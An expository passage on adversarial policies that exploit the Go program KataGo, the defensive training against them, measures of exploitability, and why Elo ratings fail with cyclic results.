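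Some blind spots don't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had already been trained on ring positions. The adversary took 6% as much computation to train as KataGo, and it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a superhuman setting.

This adversary wins because KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo plays a stone next to one of its own where the adversary can capture both with a single stone. Normally KataGo could immediately capture that stone in return, but this would recreate the board as it was before KataGo added its stone, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the extra time to make a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life.

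*Positional adversarial training*, a page of the project's website, follows one of these games. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances reaches 98% by move 24. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when doing so is still harmless, and repeats the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, and from then on offering stones there is dangerous. KataGo does so at move 344, and the adversary's group comes alive. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it does the same on the left side and loses the lead for good.

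Giving away the two stones would gain KataGo nothing even if superko did not apply. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, but that input can mark the recapture only once the two stones are gone. To avoid the mistake, KataGo has to detect the problem two moves earlier.

Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when the superko rule did, even though that rule decided the game. Wu suspects this is because the exact form of the rule rarely affects which move is right. The same shape also arises in ordinary games through a different order of moves, where it is harmless, and the network may have learned that it is always harmless.

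This mistake is only two or three moves deep, and more search fixes it much more easily than it fixes the ring mistake. Pelrine used the gift attack to beat KataGo at one visit per move but failed in several games at 256 and 512 visits. The positions were set up, but KataGo never offered the stones. According to the website, the adversary has also learned to balance the rest of the board, which is hard for a human to judge. If there is a much better move elsewhere, KataGo plays it, and if KataGo searches the local position for too long, it finds the danger.

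### Wrong evaluations in life-and-death problems

Researchers can seldom prove who is winning in a whole-board position, but they can prove the answers to some life-and-death problems, which ask whether one group can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that do this. The programs combine a search with a small AlphaZero-style network, so the proofs show where the network is wrong.

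Two of the problems depend on a rare trick called *ishinoshita*, or a close relative of it. A player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays into the space they leave and captures some of the opponent's stones in return. The network rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In one problem, it gave White 0.99 in a position that Black wins. In the other, it gave Black 0.99 right after White's correct first move. The search eventually lowered the second value to −0.95, but examined about 251,000 positions to solve the problem. A version that stored and reused local patterns needed about 23,000.

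Shih and colleagues suggest that these patterns might be too uncommon in the training data, but they did not count how often the patterns appear there. They also chose these problems because the patterns were unusual, so the examples can't show that the network errs more often on rare patterns than on common ones. The network also misjudged the first two moves in a problem they chose for a different reason.

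## Can the weakness be trained out of a Go program?

If KataGo misjudges rings because it seldom encounters them, training on more games with rings should help. KataGo's developers have trained it this way since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues attacked the resulting networks, then tried a more aggressive training scheme that alternates between attack and defense. Both kinds of training stopped the attacks they covered, but KataGo remained vulnerable to new attacks on rings. Against deep search, these new attacks win less often than the original did.

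### What would count as a fix?

Since perfect play is out of reach, Tseng and colleagues define three kinds of robustness that fall short of it.

A program is human-robust if no opponent can draw it into a losing blunder that a human of ordinary skill would avoid. Under the definition, an all-knowing observer picks certain turns for a human to play in the program's place, without telling the human why. If the human would consistently and deliberately turn losses into wins, the program fails. "Deliberately" excludes beginners who save a group by accident while making needless captures. The set of possible opponents is fixed in advance, because otherwise one could invent an opponent that resigns whenever a human takes over, and no program could pass.

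Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. Let C(A) be the computation it takes to train an adversary A. For a program π, robustness at level p is

min C(A), over all A that win at least a fraction 1 − p of their games against π,

where A may use no more computation per move than π. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this number, because a cheaper attack may exist that nobody has tried. At p = 0.5 the limit is never higher than the cost of training π itself, since a copy of π wins half its games against π.

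Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself whose search budget stayed fixed. A program lacks this robustness if it needs much more search to beat an adversary than to beat its copy.

### KataGo's own defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions modeled on the cyclic adversary's games. Go players online then found other kinds of rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as the developers added these. KataGo plays both sides from each position and learns from the result which side was really ahead. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. It uses few games because each one starts close to the difficult moment, but someone has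 to know which positions to include.

The network learned gradually. Two months in, Wu wrote in a discussion titled *Go has been un-solved* that KataGo's predictions were still improving from one network to the next. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, and the adversary eventually stopped winning.

Wang and colleagues restored the attack by training their adversary further, against KataGo's network of May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against a series of KataGo networks as the project released them. It won 65% of games against the strongest network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536.

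In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary, and from the gift attack, to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the adversary won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But when the researchers trained the adversary from May 2023 against the May 2024 network, the new attack won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They estimate that these networks need only about 64 visits to be superhuman, so the network lost more than half its games even with about a thousand times that much search.

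The new adversary builds larger, oblong rings. It also works against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. The network was therefore already vulnerable to larger rings before the February patch, and the 27% figure understated how exploitable it was. Every win rate in these experiments is likewise a lower limit on how exploitable a network is, because it reflects only the best attack found so far.

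Kellin Pelrine's attempts to copy these attacks by hand also show that the defense made one version hard for a human but left an easier one open. Pelrine needed more than 20 tries to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the first adversary's method. *Positional adversarial training* reports that KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. Pelrine finally won by threatening a valuable string of stones attached to the ring, with moves that also filled the ring's liberties. The team suspects that the obvious purpose of these moves hid the danger to the ring. With the larger rings, Pelrine beat the same network on the third try, at 4,096 visits.

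### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Positional training waits for people to discover attacks. Tseng and colleagues automated the discovery in a scheme they call iterated adversarial training. It begins with the undefended KataGo network of June 2022, v₀, and the original cyclic adversary, a₀. Round n has two steps:

1. The researchers freeze the adversary aₙ₋₁ and continue training the victim vₙ₋₁. It plays 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. When its win rate against the adversary levels off, the result is vₙ.
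2. They freeze vₙ and continue training aₙ₋₁ against it, starting with a victim that searches very little and raising its visits as the adversary improves. The result is aₙ.

Playing 18% of training games against the adversary is a compromise. The victim learns only from its own moves, so these games supply about 10% of its training data. In trial runs, a share of 20% or more often damaged KataGo's ordinary play, while 5% or less slowed its learning of the defense.

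At 256 visits, each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, because the old games stayed in its training data. But few victims reached 100%, even though their opponents played very poor Go. The training also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the final victim, v₉, lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from, though it was still far above human level.

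The team then trained one last adversary, a₉, without training v₉ any further in response. The stones a₉ places inside the ring usually form a small diamond. It won 59% of games when v₉ used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. It also beat KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played before, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The attack worked on both networks even though they had learned about rings from different games.

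A real attacker would probably not have eight earlier versions of the victim to practise on. To simulate this, the researchers took a snapshot of the original adversary from before it had discovered rings and trained it directly against v₉. It still found rings, and with less than 5% of the computation used to train v₉, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The team named this the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, follows one of its games. The adversary gets KataGo to connect parts of its ring with bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a narrow gap. These joints are normally strong because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can play beside that stone and stay connected. By move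 102 KataGo has a large ring, and the adversary spends more than a hundred moves surrounding it. At move 217 the adversary threatens to split the joints. KataGo connects at moves 218 and 220, using up its own liberties each time, and makes the fatal mistake at move 222. The adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing some of the many stones the adversary had left in atari.

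In these games the adversary searched slightly more than KataGo, with 600 visits against 512, but that doesn't explain its success, because the adversary still won 13% of games against v₉ at 512 visits when it used no search.

Another new adversary started from the finished version of the original one. It passes on its first few turns, then attacks a ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When it plays Black, passing works only because a default setting stops KataGo from passing in reply, which would win the game at once on komi. Turning the setting off defeats this adversary, but Tseng and colleagues expect that training against the changed program would have produced a different adversary.

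The two low figures at 4,096 visits show that v₉ is harder to beat when it searches more, but they are weaker evidence that it is safe at that depth. Both adversaries had stopped improving, but the original adversary had also made little progress for hundreds of days of computing before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. The last adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, which proves that such a method exists against v₉ too.

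### Why does the paper's introduction give higher win rates?

According to the introduction, further training raised the original adversary's win rate against KataGo's own defense from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defense. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Tseng and colleagues add that an adversary beat their iterated defense 90% of the time, using 26% of the computation spent on the victim. Both figures are given without a visit count, and both are well above the 75% and 59% that the same paper gives for 4,096 visits.

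The costs show which attacks these probably are. The adversary that builds larger rings took 3,671 days on one V100 processor (V100-days), of which 2,223 went into the original cyclic adversary. KataGo's May 2024 network took 41,511, of which 23,099 came before the defense began. The additional cost of the attack, as a share of the additional cost of the network, is

(3,671 − 2,223) / (41,511 − 23,099) = 1,448 / 18,412 ≈ 8%.

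The 92% therefore almost certainly refers to the May 2024 network, and the 26% matches a₉. Both adversaries win less often as their victims search more, so the introduction's figures must come from fewer than 4,096 visits, probably a few hundred, because the team trained both adversaries at that level until they won about 90% of their games. The figures are consistent once visits are taken into account, but those for 4,096 and 65,536 visits are a better guide to how KataGo plays when it has time to search.

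### Is it cheaper to attack or to defend?

The 8% figure understates the compute needed to attack relative to defending, because it compares the attack with all of KataGo's training after December 2022, nearly all of it ordinary self-play. If three games in a thousand started from rings, those games took roughly 55 V100-days, and the attack took about 26 times as much. Direct measurements from the iterated scheme give a similar ratio. Over nine rounds, the defense took 282 V100-days and the attack 5,114, or 18 times as much. A fifth of the attack's total went into the last adversary, and no defense was trained in response to it.

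Training an attack therefore takes less compute than training a superhuman program from scratch, but more than patching one. The table compares the ring attacks at the same search level, 4,096 visits. An adversary's compute total includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Victim | Adversary | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's cost in V100-days | Share of victim's cost |
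|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Trained on successive networks | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger rings | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
| v₉ | Last of the nine rounds | 59% | 7,337 | 26% |
| v₉ | Atari | 4% | 1,401 | 5% |
| v₉ | Passes first | 5% | 2,434 | 9% |

*Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, concludes that new attacks on defended programs need more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The table supports this at 4,096 visits, where every successful attack on a defended network took more computation than the original and won less often. But someone who already has an adversary needs only the extra training, which took 293 V100-days for the May 2024 network. Against a victim that searches little, the defense did not increase the training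 needed. The atari adversary was winning over 60% of games against v₉ at 256 visits after 500 V100-days, which is less training than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended network.

Every defended network fails by the human standard, because an amateur can beat these ring attacks almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring dies. Extra search helps v₉ a great deal against the atari adversary, but it helps much less against a₉ than it would against a copy of v₉.

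In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, Wu argues that new versions of the attack keep appearing because nothing pushes an adversary to keep searching once it has found a ring that works. Each adversary settles somewhat arbitrarily on one or two kinds of ring and leaves the many others undiscovered. If that is right, v₉ learned about only a small sample of rings in its nine rounds of training.

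The sample of attacks was also worse than the number of rounds suggests. From the fifth round to the eighth, the adversaries never got beyond victims using 64 visits, so the next victims trained against weak attacks. Tseng and colleagues stopped when their computing budget ran out, after using about 1% as much computing on defense as KataGo's original training used. These results are good evidence that a modest amount of adversarial training is not enough. They are much weaker evidence about a program that trains against hundreds of different attacks. The researchers think that approach might work if someone finds a faster way to produce the attacks. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning during an attack so that the adversary no longer has a fixed target.

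### Are KataGo's newest networks safe?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained cyclic adversary against any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left out the larger type of network that KataGo introduced that month because their attack software didn't support it.

KataGo has since begun to use transformers, which its developers describe in the update log as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official version to support them. A transformer is now the project's highest-rated network, and the developers think training problems still limit the new design. The log includes no test against cyclic attacks. The project's ratings don't show how well a network resists these attacks, since they come only from games between KataGo networks.

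There is some reason to expect progress. From December 2022 to the newest network, KataGo's training data grew by about 2.8 times as much as it had from December 2022 to the May 2024 network. If the developers have kept the same share of games with rings, the newest network has had far more practice with them. The switch to transformers is less reassuring, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built for Go also lost to a cyclic attack. Games against the old adversaries would not show whether the weakness is gone, because KataGo's December 2023 and May 2024 networks both held up well against the original attack but lost to new ones.

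## Can a player be strong on average and still easy to exploit?

KataGo's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, while its worst losses come from games against programs trained only to beat it. A rating reflects average-case strength, or how well a player does against the opponents it usually meets. An attack tests exploitability, or how much the player loses to the opponent best able to beat it. A player can have almost perfect average-case strength and still be as exploitable as possible.

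### Two definitions

As before, u(σ, τ) is a player's average payoff from using strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ. Let D(τ) be the probability of meeting such an opponent. The player's average-case strength is

A(σ) = Σ D(τ) u(σ, τ),

summed over all opponents. Exploitability compares the player's worst result with the minimax value v*, which perfect play guarantees:

E(σ) = v* − min over τ of u(σ, τ).

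The τ that gives the minimum is the opponent's best response. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the amount a best-responding opponent wins beyond its own game value. E is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than v*.

Average-case strength depends on the choice of D, the mix of opponents, but exploitability does not. Li and colleagues replaced their test opponents in stages because a program tuned against one fixed opponent may learn only that opponent's quirks. An average can't be lower than the worst case, so A(σ) ≥ v* − E(σ), and a player with low exploitability does decently against any mix of opponents. But high average-case strength doesn't guarantee low exploitability.

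Suppose a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players swap colours between games. Then v* is 0 by symmetry, and if an attacker wins a fraction w of its games, the exploitability E is at least 2w − 1. With a 97% win rate, E is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

### A small bias in rock-paper-scissors

Consider a player who chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player's average payoff is

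0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = −0.1.

The player's exploitability is 0.1 because no opponent can win more than that on average. Against an opponent who plays each hand a third of the time, the player breaks even. In general, against an opponent who plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, the player earns an average of 0.1 × (s − p).

The player therefore wins more often than it loses against any population that plays scissors more often than paper. If half the opponents always play scissors, 30% always play rock and 20% always play paper, the player averages 0.03 per round. The equilibrium player averages 0 against the same population, so a league table would rank the exploitable player higher.

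Always playing paper wins 0.1 per round from the biased player but loses every round to scissors, so this strategy's own exploitability is 1. *StratFormer* (2026) warns more generally that a best response to one opponent can be highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong. An adversary that beats KataGo but loses to beginners is similarly exploitable.

### One bad position in a large game

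The bias in rock-paper-scissors affects every round but does the player little harm. In a large game, a player can have a flaw that almost never matters until someone looks for it.

Suppose a game is a draw under perfect play, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. A player plays perfectly except in one position, where it makes a losing move. Ordinary opponents reach that position once in 10,000 games and then always win. The player's average payoff is at most 0.0002 below a perfect player's, because the error can at worst turn a win into a loss, a difference of 2, in one game out of 10,000. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary games for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

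If an opponent can force a position that the player misplays and loses, the player loses every game to that opponent. Its exploitability is then 1, the same as that of a player who resigns on the first move. The attacker can make poor moves on the way to the position, as long as the player's error there outweighs them. If the position comes up less often in ordinary play, the player's average result gets closer to perfect but its exploitability stays at 1, so no average result short of perfect limits the worst case.

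Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove a formal version of this for programs trained to imitate records of equilibrium play. They construct a game in which the imitator errs in only one position, whose weight under equilibrium play can be made arbitrarily small. The opponent's best response to the imitator still differs from the opponent's equilibrium strategy at every move. They also show that a program can match the equilibrium exactly in every position that equilibrium play visits and still lose heavily, by an amount that grows in proportion to the effective length of the game.

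### Why don't self-play results limit the worst case?

A program that plays a copy of itself and swaps seats will break even on average, whether it plays well or badly, so the result doesn't measure how exploitable it is. The quality of the moves in those games gives some information about exploitability, but only for the positions the copies reach.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, work out how much those missing positions matter for an imitator. For N recorded games, they prove a bound of the form

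total exploitability of both players ≤ C × K / √N,

where K depends on the size of the game and the confidence required. C reflects how much more often a best response would visit a position than the recorded players did. If an attack makes some position a million times more common, the same guarantee takes a trillion times as many games. If the recorded games never reach the position at all, C is infinite and the bound is useless. Freihaut and colleagues prove that this is not just a weakness of their method. For any method that learns only from such records, there is a game in which exploitability stays above a fixed level however many records it has, even if the method knows the rules.

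A game with four outcomes, used in a proof in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022), shows why. One player picks a row to maximise the payoff, and the other picks a column to minimise it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 or 1 (never recorded) | 0.75 |

If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is row 1 against column 1, worth 0.25. If it is 1, the equilibrium is row 2 against column 2, worth 0.75. The records include both outcomes, so they cover equilibrium play in either game, but the players can't tell from them which game they are in. The row player's safest choice is to play each row with probability 1/2, which guarantees 0.125 less than perfect play would. To find out which game it is, someone has to record what happens when one player departs from the equilibrium.

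These theorems concern learning from fixed records. A program such as KataGo generates its own games and tries unusual moves, so the theorems don't prove that self-play must leave an exploitable weakness. They do show that playing perfectly in all of its own games doesn't guarantee that a program is safe. It would if those games covered every position, which is impossible in Go.

### Can anyone compute KataGo's exploitability?

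Exact exploitability is easy to compute in a small game. The same backward calculation that finds perfect play works here, except that it uses the moves the victim would make in the victim's positions. Leduc hold'em, a toy form of poker with six cards, has only 936 distinct situations in which a player must act, so researchers often use it to test their methods.

The calculation has to cover every position the attacker can bring about. Researchers managed this for a two-player form of Texas hold'em with about 10^14 decision points, but Go has around 10^170. They would also need to run the victim's search at each position to learn its reply. They couldn't skip positions that look unpromising, because those are where a blind spot is likely to be.

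Researchers therefore train an attacker and measure how well it does. For any attacker τ′,

v* − u(σ, τ′) ≤ E(σ),

because a best response does at least as well as τ′. A successful attack proves that the program is at least that exploitable, while a failed attack is consistent with any level of exploitability.

Playing more test games against one attacker doesn't show how well a player would do against a different one. According to Wang and colleagues, the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 32 visits per move. Statistically, that puts the adversary's true win rate below about 6%, but further training soon produced an adversary that won often, even against much deeper search.

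The same doubt applies when attacks become less successful as a program trains. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training attackers against successive versions. The attackers earned about one point per round against an early version and less against later ones. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder for that kind of attacker to find, so the paper rightly treats its figures as lower bounds on Solly's exploitability.

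### How a better attack changed the result in Go

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) presents a general way to train such attackers, developed at about the same time as Wang and colleagues' work. The method closely resembles victim-play. In games with hidden cards, the attacker also estimates how likely each possible hand is from how the victim plays.

The method was first tested on seven small games where the exact exploitability was known. Against strategies that only approximated an equilibrium, the attacker found between 94.9% and 99.9% of that exploitability. This is good evidence that the method works in small games, but weaker evidence that it works in Go, where nobody can check how much an attacker has missed.

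Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero to play Go, one whose value network learned from the final result of each game and one whose value network learned from value estimates 25 steps later. The first won only 23.25% of games against the second. But when both versions used 800 visits per move, the trained attacker won about 20% of games against the first and 40% against the second. The researchers concluded that the weaker version was less exploitable.

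The figures don't establish which version is more exploitable. The stronger version beat the weaker one in 76.75% of games, so a best response to the weaker version must win at least that often. The trained attacker won only 20% of its games against the weaker version, so it was far from a best response. It also did worse against each version than a copy of that version would, since a copy wins half its games. The experiment is useful for showing which version was easier for this attacker to beat with the training it had, but it doesn't measure exploitability.

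The researchers then trained the attacker on a curriculum, starting with a victim that used one visit and raising the number in steps to 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that the 800-visit program played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

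A better training schedule raised the attacker's win rate at 800 visits from at most 40% to about 65%. A researcher who stopped after the first attack could have concluded that AlphaZero wins most games even against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Evenly matched programs in a card game

Recent experiments with *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game designed for AI research, compare average-case strength with resistance to attack more directly. Each player builds a deck and uses it to try to reduce the other's health to zero. ByteRL, a program from ByteDance, won the game's 2022 competition by a large margin, and its counterpart for Hearthstone, a more popular card game, beat one of China's top ten players. ByteRL's creators trained it with a form of fictitious play that they said converges to an equilibrium.

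In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) showed that the card-game agent ByteRL was easy to exploit. They trained a network to copy ByteRL's moves from 110,000 games, and the copy won 42.4% of games against the original. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the copy against a fixed ByteRL. ByteRL built the decks for both sides, so the attack tested only the battle phase.

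The attacker won 90.4% of games when the cards came from 32 fixed pools, but only 54.2% with 1,024 pools. The 90% figure therefore applies to an attacker that could practise with the cards it would meet. The drop doesn't show that ByteRL is harder to exploit with varied cards, because the attacker had more to learn within the same limit on training.

In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) repeated the attack on ByteRL, which plays without search, and then used it on programs that look ahead. These programs sample possible hands and decks for the opponent, plan a whole turn, and choose the plan that does best on average after the opponent's reply.

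| Program under attack | Its win rate against ByteRL | Trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 samples | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 samples | 56.6% | 69.3% |

The first two programs look evenly matched when they play each other, so a tournament between them would not have shown that their results against a trained attacker are 28 points apart.

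Rubin measured the two columns under different conditions, so the two programs are less evenly matched than they look. The 50.5% comes from a version of the search program that took 64 samples and knew nothing about the opponent's choice of cards. The version under attack took 16 samples but knew the opponent's full deck list. In a separate test, knowing the list raised the search program's win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%, so the attacked version was probably somewhat stronger than ByteRL. That advantage seems too small to explain a gap of 28 points, but the study doesn't settle the question.

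Rubin also ran only one attack per program, so the difference between 16 and 64 samples could be due to chance. The result for ByteRL is better supported because two independent attacks reached almost the same figure.

### Doesn't every imperfect player have a best response?

Nobody has solved Go, so every Go program almost certainly makes mistakes that some strategy can exploit. Showing only that a program is exploitable therefore confirms what everyone already knew. Exploitability alone also doesn't show how weak a player is. The player with one bad position and the player who resigns at once both have an exploitability of 1, although they are not equally weak.

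Timbers and colleagues compared two strategies in Leduc hold'em. One folded every hand, and the other came from seven rounds of an algorithm that converges to an equilibrium. Their exact exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, so always folding was slightly better by this measure. But an attacker took much longer to learn to beat the second strategy, a difference that appears only in the attacker's training record.

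The amount of compute needed to find the exploit is therefore what matters. If an attack takes only a fraction of the compute used to train the victim, the remaining mistakes are easy enough to find that looking for them is worthwhile.

Training the adversary with little compute doesn't by itself show that it exploits a weakness in KataGo, because someone might find a way to use less compute to train a program that is better than KataGo at everything. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their adversary against humans. It loses to people whom KataGo would easily beat, so its wins against KataGo can't come from general skill.

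Timbers and colleagues point out that if attackers can't practise against a program, its worst-case performance may matter less in practice than its ordinary results. Restricting access doesn't make the program less exploitable, though, and it gives less protection against attacks that can be developed on one program and used on others, such as the cyclic attack.

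## Can a single rating describe how strong a player is?

An Elo rating sums up a player's strength in one number. Elo ratings cannot describe the results among KataGo, the adversary that beats it and the amateurs who beat the adversary. KataGo beats those amateurs, so each of the three would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible.

### How Elo ratings work

If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, Elo's formula gives i's probability of beating j as

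p_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400)).

After each game, player i's rating changes by η × (S − p_ij), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and η is typically 16 or 32. An unexpected win therefore changes the rating more than an expected one. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Statisticians call the formula for p_ij the Bradley–Terry model, and often fit all the ratings at once by choosing those that make the recorded results most likely.

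The formula assumes that one number per player fixes the odds of every pairing. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains how strong this assumption is by counting pairings and ratings. A group of n players has n(n − 1)/2 pairings but only n − 1 free ratings, because only the differences between ratings matter. For 100 players, 99 numbers must account for 4,950 win rates.

A single rating per player can describe strength only if odds multiply. If A beats B ten times for every loss, and B does the same to C, then A must beat C 100 times for every loss. To write this as a sum, let L_ij = 400 × log₁₀(p_ij / p_ji), where p_ij is the probability that i beats j. L_ij is the rating lead that would explain i's results against j, and Elo requires L_ik = L_ij + L_jk for every three players.

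### Three players who cannot be ranked

The cyclic adversary beat KataGo in about 97% of games. Nobody has measured exactly how often KataGo beats amateurs or amateurs beat the adversary, so suppose the favourite wins 97% of games in all three pairings.

A 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of 604 Elo points. The adversary should therefore be 604 points above KataGo, and KataGo 604 above the amateurs, so the adversary should be 1,208 points above the amateurs. But the adversary's results against the amateurs put it 604 points below them.

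*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings fit a table of results best when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If each pair here plays 100 games, every player wins 97 against one opponent and 3 against the other, for a total of 100. Equal ratings predict 50 wins against each opponent, which also adds up to 100. The best-fitting ratings are therefore equal, and they predict a 50% win rate in all three pairings, although one player wins 97% of the games in each.

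This result depends on every pair playing equally often. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when the leads don't add up, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. If the adversary and the amateurs never play each other, Elo fits the remaining games perfectly and predicts that the adversary would beat the amateurs 99.9% of the time, though it actually loses to them almost every time. If the adversary plays only amateurs, as it did on the KGS server, the ratings predict that it would lose 99.9% of its games to KataGo, though it actually wins almost all of them.

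Balduzzi and colleagues point out that copies of a player also distort ratings, because a program's Elo rating rises when many copies of an opponent it beats are added. With ten copies of KataGo in the pool and every pair playing equally often, the adversary is rated about 680 points above the amateurs, even though they beat it 97% of the time.

### Separating ratings from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues split any complete table of results into a transitive part, which ratings can describe, and a cyclic part, which they can't. A player's rating is its average lead over all n players, counting itself as zero:

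r_i = (1/n) × Σ L_ij, summed over j.

The cyclic part is whatever the ratings leave unexplained:

C_ij = L_ij − (r_i − r_j).

Each player's cyclic advantages over some opponents exactly cancel its disadvantages against others. Elo ratings can reproduce the whole table only if C is zero everywhere, which happens when L_ij + L_jk + L_ki = 0 for every three players i, j and k. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) extends the split from a finite table to all the players that a given type of neural network could represent.

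In the 97% example, each player leads one opponent by 604 points and trails the other by 604. All three ratings are zero, and the entire table is cyclic. A more realistic version has KataGo beating amateurs in 9,999 games out of 10,000, a lead of 1,600 points:

| Pairing | Actual lead | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary over KataGo | 604 | −332 | 936 |
| KataGo over amateurs | 1,600 | 664 | 936 |
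| Amateurs over adversary | 604 | −332 | 936 |

The ratings now favour KataGo over the adversary and the adversary over the amateurs. Both predictions are wrong because the cyclic part is larger than the rating differences. When the cyclic part is smaller, it changes the odds but not the favourite. Results can therefore have a cyclic part without forming a cycle, as Singh and Davidov (2026) also point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*.

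The exact ratings also depend on the fitting method. An ordinary Elo fit matches numbers of wins rather than leads, and would put KataGo only about 7 points above the adversary in this example.

Go programs formed a milder cycle before anyone attacked KataGo. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and one using its policy network, with an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five others predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

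Their alternative, multidimensional Elo, gives each player two extra numbers, a and b, and adds a_i b_j − b_i a_j to the natural logarithm of i's odds against j. This term can represent a cycle. If KataGo, the adversary and the amateurs have equal ratings and their (a, b) coordinates are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2 centred on the origin, the formula gives the favourite in each pairing a 97% chance of winning. The method also correctly predicted the favourite in each pairing of the AlphaGo and Zen cycle. That is weak evidence of predictive power, since it used 24 numbers to describe the 28 pairings among eight programs.

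### Ratings can fail without a cycle

A wrong Elo prediction doesn't prove that a cycle exists. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games where the players have a clear order but Elo ranks them incorrectly. Suppose player 1 beats both others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 2 wins more games in total, so Elo rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and gives player 2 a 61% chance of winning when they meet, although the true chance is 45%.

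Bertrand and colleagues propose rating each player with two numbers, a strength s and a consistency v. The log-odds of i beating j are then v_i × v_j × (s_i − s_j), so a consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. They fitted this kind of model to millions of games by strong human players. Chess was fully transitive once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other, while StarCraft looked less transitive even among pairs with more than 200. The chess result covers people playing their usual opponents, so it doesn't rule out cycles that involve someone trained to beat one particular player.

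### Do cycles disappear near the top?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies in games people enjoy are arranged like a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and width represents how much strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle because there are many ways to play at a mediocre level. It narrows again towards the tip, so the outcome among the best players should depend mostly on skill and hardly at all on style.

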